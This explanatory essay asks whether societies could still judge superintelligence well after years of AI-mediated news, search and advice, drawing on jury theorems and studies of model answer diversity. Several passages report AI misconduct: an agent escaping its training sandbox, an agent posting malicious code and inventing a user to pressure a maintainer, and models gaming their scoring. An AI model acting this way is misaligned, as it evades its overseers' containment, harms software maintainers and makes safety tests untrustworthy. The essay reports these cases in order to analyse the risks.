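# Could societies still reason well about superintelligence after twenty years of AI-mediated information?

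## The scenario: two decades of AI-mediated information before superintelligence

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and research. An AI that is brilliant in only one field does not qualify. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) notes that in November 2026 mathematicians were absorbing an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. That month, the leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, still wrote of superintelligence as something in the future.

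If superintelligence arrived in the 2040s, people would by then have spent two decades getting their news, search results, advice and political argument largely through AI systems. The voters, legislators, regulators and company boards deciding what to do about superintelligence would have learned much of what they knew about AI from these systems. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Epistemic Risks* that this kind of dependence could weaken humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well, though they also think AI could improve it.

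Most of these systems are language models, programs that developers train on huge collections of text, and often images, video and code, to produce human-like language. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini is a language model that people converse with. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, point out that such models store a vast amount of information about the world in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model can therefore answer a question without looking anything up, in which case the reader has no source document to check.

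Besides answering questions, an AI agent acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. It browses the web, carries out multi-step tasks and deals with other software on a user's behalf. Marchal and colleagues at Google reserve the term "epistemic AI agent" for a system that pursues knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and whose actions shape the information other people encounter. An assistant that reads the papers every morning, decides what its owner should hear about and posts corrections on a public forum would qualify. They set aside the disputed philosophical question of whether such a system really believes anything, because the effect on people is the same either way.

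AI-mediated information is information that an AI system selects, summarises, writes or argues for before a person receives it. The degree of interference varies widely. Selection leaves the original text intact for anyone who wants to read it, but people often read a summary instead of the original.

### Four channels in 2026

The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, gives a baseline for one country. Forty-nine per cent said they use AI chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. About a quarter use one every day. In the full write-up of the survey, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that roughly seven in ten non-users think they are unlikely to start within a year, most often because they aren't interested.

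Chatbots have made less headway in news than in any other channel. For its annual Digital News Report, the Reuters Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Oxford, used a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The report's chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source. By comparison, 54% get news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' own sites and apps, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026) records no rise in chatbot use for news in the UK or the US.

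People who get news from chatbots use them for more than headlines. Across 45 markets, 42% of these users ask follow-up questions, 34% ask for summaries and 33% ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is, even though the chatbot competes with that source for readers' trust. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. That is fewer than half of the users, and people tend to overstate such habits in surveys. AI also reaches readers who never open a chatbot. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of published US news articles.

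More US adults read AI summaries in search results than use chatbots. Someone who searches for how to renew a passport can read the summary above the links and close the page. In the Pew survey, 60% of US adults read such summaries, and another 10% are not sure whether they do. Only 49% use chatbots, so at least one adult in ten reads AI summaries without using a chatbot. People can also skip the search engine, and 42% of adults search for information with a chatbot. According to the Reuters Institute, Google in the UK shows original reporting instead of AI summaries for queries about breaking news, but offers summaries for queries about the background. This matters for public argument because people who look up how a war came about are forming a judgment about it, and they may get a summary rather than the articles shown to people who look up the day's events.

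People seeking advice describe a personal situation and ask what to do, as when a patient describes a rash and asks whether it can wait until Monday. One US adult in five has asked a chatbot for medical advice, the same share has asked about diet and fitness, and one in ten has turned to a chatbot for emotional support. The worldwide figures come from OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT. Its *From asking to doing* (2026) counts more than a billion ChatGPT users and lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses. Outside work, people mostly "ask", which OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines as seeking information or clarification, as opposed to having the chatbot produce something. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes an earlier study of 1.5 million conversations. Guidance accounted for 28.3% of them and information-seeking for 21.3%, according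 to *What ChatGPT Users Want*.

Persuasion is the hardest of the four to count. In its most innocent form, a voter who is undecided about a ballot measure asks a chatbot for the best case for voting yes. A campaign could also send the same case, tailored to each reader, to a million people who did not ask for it. The Pew survey has no category for either. People report why they open a chatbot, and hardly anyone opens one to have their mind changed. Persuasion happens inside the other three channels, in the wording of a summary or the slant of advice, so the figures for news, search and advice give at best a rough idea of how many people are exposed to it.

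AI mediation of information is still at an early stage. In 2026 AI systems already mediate at least some search results for a majority of Americans, but they are a minor source of news nearly everywhere. The scenario requires much heavier use. Use might grow as younger people age, since 17% of the youngest group in the Reuters Institute's survey use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. The evidence on trust is more ambiguous. Only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, but 44% of users do. This could be because using chatbots builds trust or because people who already trust them are the ones who start, and a single survey cannot separate the two. If use builds trust, chatbots will not remain a minor source of news for long.

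### The date is an assumption

Some well-placed researchers expect superintelligence far sooner than the 2040s, and these figures do not imply that it will take that long. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and did much to develop the training of AI models on people's ratings of their answers, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He saw meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed. In an interview that month (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, unless something slows development.

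If Christiano is right, superintelligence will arrive before the two decades are up. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027, the public would have had about five years of exposure, and half of the public (in the United States, at least) would have had barely any. AI's effects on people's judgment within a single conversation would still matter. Slow effects, such as a generation that has never searched without AI or skills that fade over a career, would not have had time to build up.

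The 2040s are still worth thinking through, partly because several people are now trying to delay superintelligence. If laboratories or governments hold AI capability below some limit for years, the world will be roughly as this scenario describes, with very capable AI everywhere for a long time before superintelligence arrives.

### What a society would have to decide

Proposals of this kind are also the best examples of a high-stakes AI decision, meaning a choice about whether, when and on what conditions anyone may build or release systems near or beyond human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose that AI laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities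 grow, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

Altman and Brockman favour measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that predicts each next word no better than a random pick from ten equally likely words has a perplexity of ten, and better models score lower. They say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not state where that threshold lies, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. They say society should decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

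The US Congress has more detailed proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, none of which was law in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its three sponsors, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow. Its emergency halting powers would apply almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take 18 months to come into force.

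Meanwhile, the companies make many decisions on their own. On the day of OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. He also announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, Landymore reports. A society would need to be able to discuss questions such as why the wait is 14 days and not 140.

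In the Pew survey, 63% of US adults said that AI is advancing too quickly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. But knowing that most people want AI to advance more slowly isn't enough for a regulator to decide which threshold to set or what evidence should change it.

Such choices would be hard for any society, even one without AI-mediated information. A legislature that sets a fuel tax too high can cut it the next year, but nobody could revise a policy after an AI takeover. In a lecture transcribed in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems are in control and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. People who doubt that this is possible will see these choices as ordinary regulation that can be corrected later. So before a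 society can tell how careful to be, it has to judge how recoverable its mistakes would be, without making one to find out.

Even without a disaster, feedback is poor. Limits that are too strict prevent cures and inventions, but no one can point to the ones that never appeared. If a limit is too loose and nothing goes wrong, observers can't tell whether the system was safe or they were lucky. Some warnings do arrive in time. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from its training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project and invented a supportive user to put pressure on the maintainer. But lessons from today's systems carry over only if stronger ones fail in equally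 visible ways. One reason to doubt that they will, given by Christiano and Hinton, is that training rewards a model for scoring well, and models are learning to game the scoring. The more they do so, the weaker a clean test record is as evidence of safety.

The subject is also technically difficult. Few voters could say what a given fall in perplexity means for their safety, and experts have no settled answer either. Hinton compared humans supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. No one has time to master every difficult subject, so people rely on others who know more. That works tolerably when the expert is a human being with a reputation to lose and rivals eager to point out mistakes.

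In the scenario, though, the obvious expert to ask is an AI system. Forty-four per cent of US adults already use ChatGPT, which is made by the company whose proposed limits are under consideration. A citizen who asks ChatGPT whether those limits are strict enough, or whether the SAFE AI Act goes too far, is taking advice from the kind of system the decision is about, built by a company the decision would bind.

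## What it means for a society to reason well

Collective epistemic capacity is a society's ability to gather evidence, pool it, criticise it, correct its errors and use the result in decisions. A bad answer from ChatGPT about the SAFE AI Act does little harm if only one citizen gets it, but if millions get the same answer, the harm depends largely on whether anyone else has looked into the matter, whether their findings reach the people who decide, and whether those people then change course.

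Suppose an AI company announces that its new model is safe. A society gathers evidence when people who don't depend on the company run their own tests, since rerunning the company's tests on the company's data adds very little. It pools this evidence when a result from a laboratory in Seoul reaches the regulator in Washington who needs it. Critics look for flaws in everybody's tests, including the ones whose results they like. If the claim turns out to be false, the company and the newspapers that repeated it have to withdraw it. All this work is useful only if it changes what the regulator does.

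Parent (2026) points out in *Democracy as a scaled collective intelligence process* that some corrections go deeper than others. A government that has set too loose a limit on AI capability can tighten it. At a deeper level, it might discover that perplexity was a poor guide to danger, or that it had been pursuing the wrong goal. The deepest correction is to change how it develops and tests theories. That would be hard for a society that gets its theories from AI systems, because it would have to examine those systems, probably with their help.

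A society can have clever citizens and still reason badly. An AI company could employ a hundred brilliant engineers who have each noticed a different flaw in a model, and release the model anyway because nobody let them share what they found.

A society can reason well and still be wrong at a given moment. In 1980 most doctors wrongly blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, but they were able to discover their mistake. Two Australian researchers, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, blamed a bacterium, sceptics tested the idea, and by the mid-1990s doctors were treating ulcers with antibiotics.

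Consensus is a poor guide too. Suppose twenty advisers judge independently and are each right 90% of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent on about 61% of questions. If all twenty agreed on every hard question, that would be a reason to suspect they weren't independent.

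Legitimacy is also separate from reasoning well. A referendum can be free and fair even if most voters relied on a false report, and a secret committee of well-chosen scientists might reason very well without having any right to decide.

### Why independence matters

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the first jury theorem, which shows when a majority is more reliable than its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out his assumptions. Voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right. Their judgments are independent, so one voter's mistake does not make another's more or less likely. Under these assumptions, adding voters makes a correct majority more likely, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

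If voters are each right 60% of the time and judge independently, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. On average 61 of the 101 vote correctly and only 51 need to, so the majority errs only when about ten more voters than usual are wrong. But if all 101 copy one source that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time, no better than a single voter.

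Most people fall somewhere between always copying others and always judging for themselves. In the opinion-leader model, each voter copies a leader with some probability and otherwise relies on private judgment. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that when the leader and the voters are equally competent, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the probability of copying. If voters copy the leader about 32% of the time, the correlation between their votes is therefore 0.1.

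That sounds harmless. Statisticians have a formula that converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand judges count as about ten independent ones, and so do a million, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

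The formula measures how much random error is left after averaging everyone's judgments. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that it doesn't predict how often a majority will be right, and the opinion-leader model shows why. Suppose a thousand voters and their leader are each right 60% of the time, and the voters copy the leader 32% of the time. When the leader is right, nearly three votes in four are correct. When the leader is wrong, only about two in five are. The majority is therefore right almost exactly when the leader is, 60% of the time. Ten independent voters would be right 73% of the time, so here the formula makes the crowd look more reliable than it is.

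They would do better if they copied less. By Karge's threshold, a large crowd whose members are right 60% of the time on their own can reliably outvote a mistaken leader if each person copies the leader less than one time in six. The limit drops to one in eleven if they are right only 55% of the time, and rises to four in nine at 90%. People whose judgment is barely better than a coin toss therefore face the strictest limit, though they have the most reason to copy.

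Asking several chatbots doesn't avoid the problem, at least with current models. Hossain and colleagues had three leading models from different companies judge which of two answers was better. On one test set, each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine older models counted as about two. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have all been wrong together.

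Judgments can also be dependent when nobody copies anybody. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors in a courtroom all see the same evidence, so misleading evidence misleads them all. The same goes for regulators who read the same published safety tests. If those tests point the wrong way one time in ten, adding more regulators pushes the majority's accuracy towards 90%, and getting beyond that requires a new test.

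### When variety helps

Independence is closely related to diversity. By Lu Hong and Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem, the squared error of a group's average estimate of a number equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates.

Suppose a country had 10 serious AI accidents last year, and three people guess 6, 12 and 15. Their average guess is 11, which has a squared error of 1. Their individual squared errors are 16, 4 and 25, which average 15. The difference between 15 and 1 is the variance of their guesses, 14. If the other two copy the best guesser, so that all three say 12, both copiers become more accurate and the average individual error falls from 15 to 4, but the group's error rises from 1 to 4.

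More variety doesn't always help. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, stresses that diversity and individual error aren't independent, since changing anyone's guess usually changes both. If the third person makes a wild guess of 24 instead of 15, the variance quadruples to 56, but the average individual squared error rises by more, so the group's squared error goes from 1 to 16.

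Hong and Page's better-known result is that a random group of problem-solvers can beat a group of the best individual solvers. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reran their simulation, in which solvers look for a high value on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value from 1 to 100. Every solver has three jump lengths between 1 and 12. It jumps whenever that leads to a higher value, and gets stuck when none of its three jumps does. Group members take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck. Nine solvers picked at random beat the nine best individual solvers in 97.6% of 1,000 runs, although the margin was small (an average value of 94.8 against 92.5). The best solvers tend to have the same jump lengths, so they get stuck in the same places.

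In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson's *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* criticized both the simulation and the theorem that Hong and Page published with it. The theorem is false as stated because it also needs the assumption that no two answers have the same value. With that assumption added, it is trivial. Hong and Page already assume that every solver sometimes fails alone and that someone in the pool can always improve on an imperfect answer, so the whole pool must beat any number of copies of its best member. Thompson also ran the simulation with groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than the typical random group. She concluded that randomness explained the simulation's result.

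Thompson is right about the theorem. The simulation holds up better, since Grim and colleagues reproduced its main result and note that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones. But they also found a serious limit, which is that the best solvers on a random ring are merely lucky, and success on one ring doesn't predict success on the next. When the researchers gave neighbouring points similar values, so that skill carried over from one problem to another, groups of experts typically won. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews research that fits this result, in which diversity matters more for estimates and ability matters more for hard technical problems. Decisions about superintelligence need many different estimates of how likely a model is to escape its developers' control, and also a few people who are good at proofs to check a proof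 that it can't escape.

### What discussion adds

Discussion can also help people reason better. In the Wason selection task, a standard logic puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, but many people pick E and 4. According to *Making better decisions in groups*, only 10–20% of individuals get it right, compared with around 70% of groups.

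Voting could not produce that result, because if 20% of people know the answer, a majority of five will be right about 6% of the time. But 67% of groups of five will include at least one person who knows it, so the groups do about as well as we would expect if whoever has the answer can usually convince the others. Condorcet's theorem requires most people to be right more often than wrong, but discussion can work even when most people start out wrong, provided they can recognise a good reason when they hear one.

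The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain this by arguing that humans evolved to reason in order to persuade others and to judge others' arguments. People are biased and lazy when they defend their own opinions, and much more demanding about other people's. In a group they can divide the work, with each side making its own case and finding the flaws in the other's. Someone who reasons alone, or with a chatbot that agrees with everything, makes a case without anyone else looking for its flaws.

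The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas based democratic authority on discussion. He argued that people should be able to accept a decision because of the reasons for it, after a debate open to everyone it affects. His is mainly a theory of legitimacy, whereas the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that decisions tend to be better when many people deliberate than when a few decide. Landemore relied heavily on a theorem by Hong and Page, and Romaniega argues that this theorem, properly applied, would favour rule by the knowledgeable instead. His objection weakens her argument from the theorem but doesn't affect the experiments on group discussion. However, the card puzzle in those experiments has an answer that anyone can check, and questions about superintelligence often don't. Some of these questions also depend on values, such as how much risk is worth taking for a cure, and it is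 disputed whether they have a correct answer at all.

A drawback of discussion is that people who have talked to each other are no longer independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberation as the sharing of sources. Everyone learns what only one member knew, so each person judges better, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. If the first speaker is confident and wrong, the others may just agree. A group whose members have all read the same thing has little to share. Deliberation therefore depends on people having learned different things beforehand, and AI-mediated information might remove those differences even if the debate stayed lively.

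### Two towns

Two hypothetical towns each have 101 residents, who settle yes-or-no questions by majority vote. In Onewell, everyone asks the same adviser, who is right 99% of the time. In Manywells, each resident consults a different source, and each source is right 60% of the time, independently of the others.

Out of a thousand questions, Onewell gets about ten wrong and Manywells gets about twenty wrong. If reasoning well means giving correct answers, Onewell reasons better than Manywells, and with far less effort.

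But on the ten questions that Onewell gets wrong, all 101 residents agree, exactly as they do on the other 990, so they can't tell from the vote which ten to worry about. When Manywells gets a question wrong, at least 45 residents nearly always have the right answer. The split alone doesn't show that the majority is wrong, because Manywells is also split when it is right. Still, someone in town already holds the correct view and has a motive to look for evidence. The residents have a good chance of catching the mistake if they argue and check, but if they only count the votes, they will notice no more than Onewell does.

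Onewell doesn't need other sources to catch its adviser's mistakes on subjects like rain, where people can see for themselves whether a forecast was right. It does need them on questions where mistakes never become apparent, or become apparent too late. Suppose a new owner takes over the adviser and its accuracy falls to 80%. Onewell would then be wrong on two hundred questions in a thousand and have nothing to compare the answers with. In Manywells, a new owner who corrupted one of the sources would gain only one vote.

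By the definition above, Onewell has more accuracy and Manywells has more capacity. For road repairs, ten mistakes are surely better than twenty, whether or not anyone notices them. The case for Onewell is weaker if one of its ten mistakes could end the town. Manywells is fragile too, since its residents would lose their advantage if they began to copy the most popular source more than one time in six. The best arrangement might be Onewell with a few residents who keep their own sources and whose job is to find the adviser's mistakes.

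### The argument for decline

The worry about AI-mediated information is that societies will come to resemble Onewell, with an adviser of uncertain quality. Stated in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Most information about AI reaches people through a few AI systems.
2. As a result, people's judgments about AI become less independent.
3. People's ability to check what the systems tell them decays.
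4. The systems, or the companies that own them, have a stake in the answers.
5. The counterweights are too weak to make up for this.

If all five hold, collective epistemic capacity will be lower when superintelligence arrives than it is today. Yang and colleagues make a related argument based on three mechanisms that they expect to amplify one another: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading (letting a tool do one's mental work), and feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas people and AI systems draw on.

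The first premise is a forecast. It isn't true of news in 2026, and it might never become true.

Even if it does, the second doesn't follow automatically, because a few systems could still give different people different answers. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) had already warned that rival persuasion tools could split the world into isolated communities that barely talk to each other. Marchal and colleagues instead fear "monocultures", in which everyone frames problems and weighs evidence the same way. The two outcomes damage different parts of capacity. A monoculture has little independent evidence to pool, while a splintered society has the evidence but doesn't share it between communities. The argument needs only one of these outcomes, but its defenders should say which, since a remedy for one could make the other worse.

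*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a case that is particularly awkward for the third premise. Someone lets an AI system decide which news sources are reliable, then believes those sources without evaluating them. Their later beliefs seem to come from newspapers, but the AI system chose the newspapers. Marchal and colleagues add that AI agents could produce information faster than anyone can verify it, until people rely on them completely in fields they no longer understand. This would also make the loss of independence worse. If people's unaided accuracy fell from 60% to 55%, the amount of copying a crowd can tolerate would drop by almost half.

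Under the fourth premise, the adviser has a stake, so it errs in the same direction each time it advises on AI regulation. Without a stake, it would sometimes make regulation look too strict and sometimes too lax, and over many decisions the mistakes would partly cancel.

A sceptic has most room to disagree on the fifth, because the counterweights may well include AI. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues pair each danger with an opportunity. The systems that could spread misinformation could also check facts, and early trials suggest that they can help people who disagree find common ground. Societies could therefore come to reason better than they do today.

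The argument also concludes only that a society would reason worse than today, which doesn't imply that it would reason too poorly for the decision. A society could lose some capacity and still have plenty if the choices about superintelligence turned out to be fairly easy or reversible. If the choices were harder than any it had faced before, it could fall short even after gaining capacity. To show that it would fall short, the argument needs a further premise about how much capacity the decision demands, which depends largely on how recoverable a mistake would be. Possibly no society has ever had enough, in which case preventing decline would not be sufficient.

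### Indicators

A score for how often people are right would rank Onewell first, so a measure of capacity has to look at the parts separately. These are some candidates:

| Part | What to measure | Sign of decline |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Correlation between people's errors on questions with known answers; share of AI safety tests that developers neither run nor pay for | The effective number of judges falls; most evidence comes from developers |
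| Pooling | How many recent findings by outside testers legislators and journalists know about | Specialists know of a problem and decision-makers don't |
| Criticism | How many errors planted in AI summaries people find, with and without AI help | People find few errors once the AI help is gone |
| Correction | Time between the refutation of a claim and its disappearance from news reports and AI answers | Refuted claims last longer |
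| Use | Share of decisions whose makers said in advance what evidence would change them, and then acted on it | New evidence arrives and policy stays the same |

The correlation between errors is the easiest of these to express as a number, but measuring it requires questions with known answers, and nobody yet knows the answers to the important questions about superintelligence. Researchers could instead use forecasts about AI that have since come true or failed. Another possible sign of a common source is a "dissent deficit", Sasahara and colleagues' term for how much less people disagree than independent judges of equal ability would. To calculate the expected disagreement, researchers would need to estimate how often the judges are right. Easy questions and differences in ability also reduce disagreement, so researchers would have to allow for both before blaming a common source. They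 would also need measurements from the 2020s to tell whether a low figure in 2045 was a decline.

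## Homogenization: many people receiving the same answers

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of information, ideas or judgments across people or AI systems. The word can refer to AI systems giving the same answers, people holding the same beliefs, or people making the same errors. Only shared errors directly harm collective judgment. If every chatbot tells its users that smoking causes cancer and they all believe it, answers and beliefs are uniform, but society is better off.

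Answers can be very uniform without containing any error. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs, but the models gave Euclid's every time. When asked a hundred times for a text about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. A student who has seen only Euclid's proof has fewer techniques for the next problem, even though the proof is correct.

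Some narrowing is deliberate. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) point out that post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, should make a model's answers less toxic and more accurate, which reduces their range. They object only when the narrowing deprives people of viewpoints they need, as it might with climate change, which has no single solution.

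Uniform answers lead to uniform errors only if the answers are wrong in the same way and enough people adopt them. Researchers know much more about the answers than about whether people adopt them.

### Counting claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, were the first to systematically measure how many different claims about the world AI systems produce. They collected 1.7 million answers by asking 27 models about 155 topics, including free speech, nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, and phrasing the request in 200 ways for each topic.

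To count distinct claims, the study used a language model to split the answers into single statements, about 70 million in all. A second program, which tests whether one statement implies another, then compared each statement with the most similar ones. Two statements counted as the same claim if each implied the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "In 1989 the Berlin Wall came down" are one claim. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" is a different claim, because the first two statements don't imply it.

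A plain count would give a claim that turns up once the same weight as a claim that turns up in every answer. Wright and colleagues therefore used Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all statements that make claim i. If a model makes four claims equally often, D is 4. If one claim accounts for 70% of its statements and the other three for 10% each, D drops to about 2.6, meaning the answers are as varied as 2.6 equally common claims would be. Rare claims show up only in large samples, so the researchers trimmed the samples to make them comparably complete.

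For comparison, they put up to 40 Google results per topic through the same process. The web pages scored 3,110 on average, and the most varied model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 2,621, which is about 16% less. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) says GPT-5 was 18.7% less varied than search, but 18.7% is how much more varied search was than GPT-5. The true gap was probably larger, because the search sample was less complete than the others.

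The gap has been shrinking. Over about three years, variety rose in every family of models except Qwen, with the biggest jumps in Google's Gemma 3 and in GPT-5. Giving models search results raised the average score from about 940 to about 1,600. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may have caught up with search. But larger models tended to be less varied than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more. On topics tied to particular countries, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia better than the local-language one in five of eight countries, and the local-language one was not clearly the better match in any of them.

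These scores measure what a whole population could find. Few people read forty web pages about the Berlin Wall, and someone who reads one chatbot answer may well see more claims than someone who clicks on the first link. But a thousand people who read different pages would have more to tell each other than a thousand who asked GPT-5. The scores also don't measure accuracy. A web page that gets the date of the Wall's fall wrong adds as much variety as one that describes a forgotten document, so mistakes may account for some of search's lead over AI.

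### One question, 241 models

AI systems agree much more than experts do about the existential risk from AI, a question central to any decision about superintelligence. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model answered five times at each reasoning setting it offered, giving a probability, a 90% confidence range, the most likely cause and a short explanation.

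| | 241 AI models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

Each model's figure is an average of five runs at its default setting, which hides some of the variation users would see. Based on Kauk's reliability statistics, single answers would have a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

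Newer models agreed more closely, although their estimates were no higher or lower. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among later ones. Price made more difference to the estimates. A typical model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) put the risk at 7%, and one priced at $16 put it at 13.2%. Chinese models gave slightly higher estimates than American ones. More reasoning hardly changed the estimates, but it raised the upper end of the ranges. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause was loss of control over AI.

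Kauk doesn't treat these answers as independent judgments. Of the explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and the models' training data may well have included the 2023 survey. If the answers mostly repeat an average of what people have written, adjusted by developers' choices in post-training, asking 241 models gives little more evidence than asking a few.

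Nobody knows the true probability, so 10% can't be called an error. It could easily be a better estimate than the typical researcher's, since an average of many opinions is often more accurate than most of the opinions in it. But a legislator who asks three chatbots and gets "about 10%" from each may think the experts agree. A legislator who knew that researchers' answers range from 0% to 100% would have more reason to fund research into why they disagree, or to prefer rules that could be tightened later. Kauk used a single English prompt and gave the models no web access. A longer conversation might well reveal the disagreement, but only to people who thought to ask about it.

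### Half of the AI's error

Suppose a jury has to estimate how many people a chemical leak made ill. The true number is 200. Each juror judges independently and is typically off by about 60, some too high and some too low. Most of these errors cancel, so the average of 12 jurors is typically off by about 17, and the average of a thousand by about 2.

Now all the jurors ask the same AI system, which says 260, and each moves halfway towards that number. A juror who would have said 180 says 220, and one who would have said 250 says 255. The jury's error is now

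½ × (the jurors' average error) + ½ × (the AI's error)

The first part shrinks as the jury grows, but the second part is always 30. A jury of 12 is now typically off by about 31 and a jury of a thousand by 30, because averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. Correlated errors limit the effective number of judges for the same reason.

Each juror acted reasonably. The AI is no less accurate than they are, and moving halfway to its estimate cuts a juror's typical error from 60 to about 42. But the jury as a whole has become less accurate. It will also feel more certain, because the spread of its estimates has halved.

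How accurate the AI has to be depends on how many people use it. Moving halfway toward the AI's answer makes a single juror more accurate on average as long as the AI is off by less than about 104. The limit falls to 30 for a jury of 12 and to about 3 for a jury of a thousand. An AI can therefore be a good adviser for one person but a bad one for an electorate. If the AI is exactly right, moving halfway halves each juror's error and the jury's error.

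### Do people converge?

People respond to AI answers in different ways. In an experiment described in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases and moved away from its position in 19.3%. In another 28.7%, the AI agreed with them and they then held their view more strongly, and in 22.1% their beliefs didn't change. The same answers can therefore leave a population with quite different beliefs.

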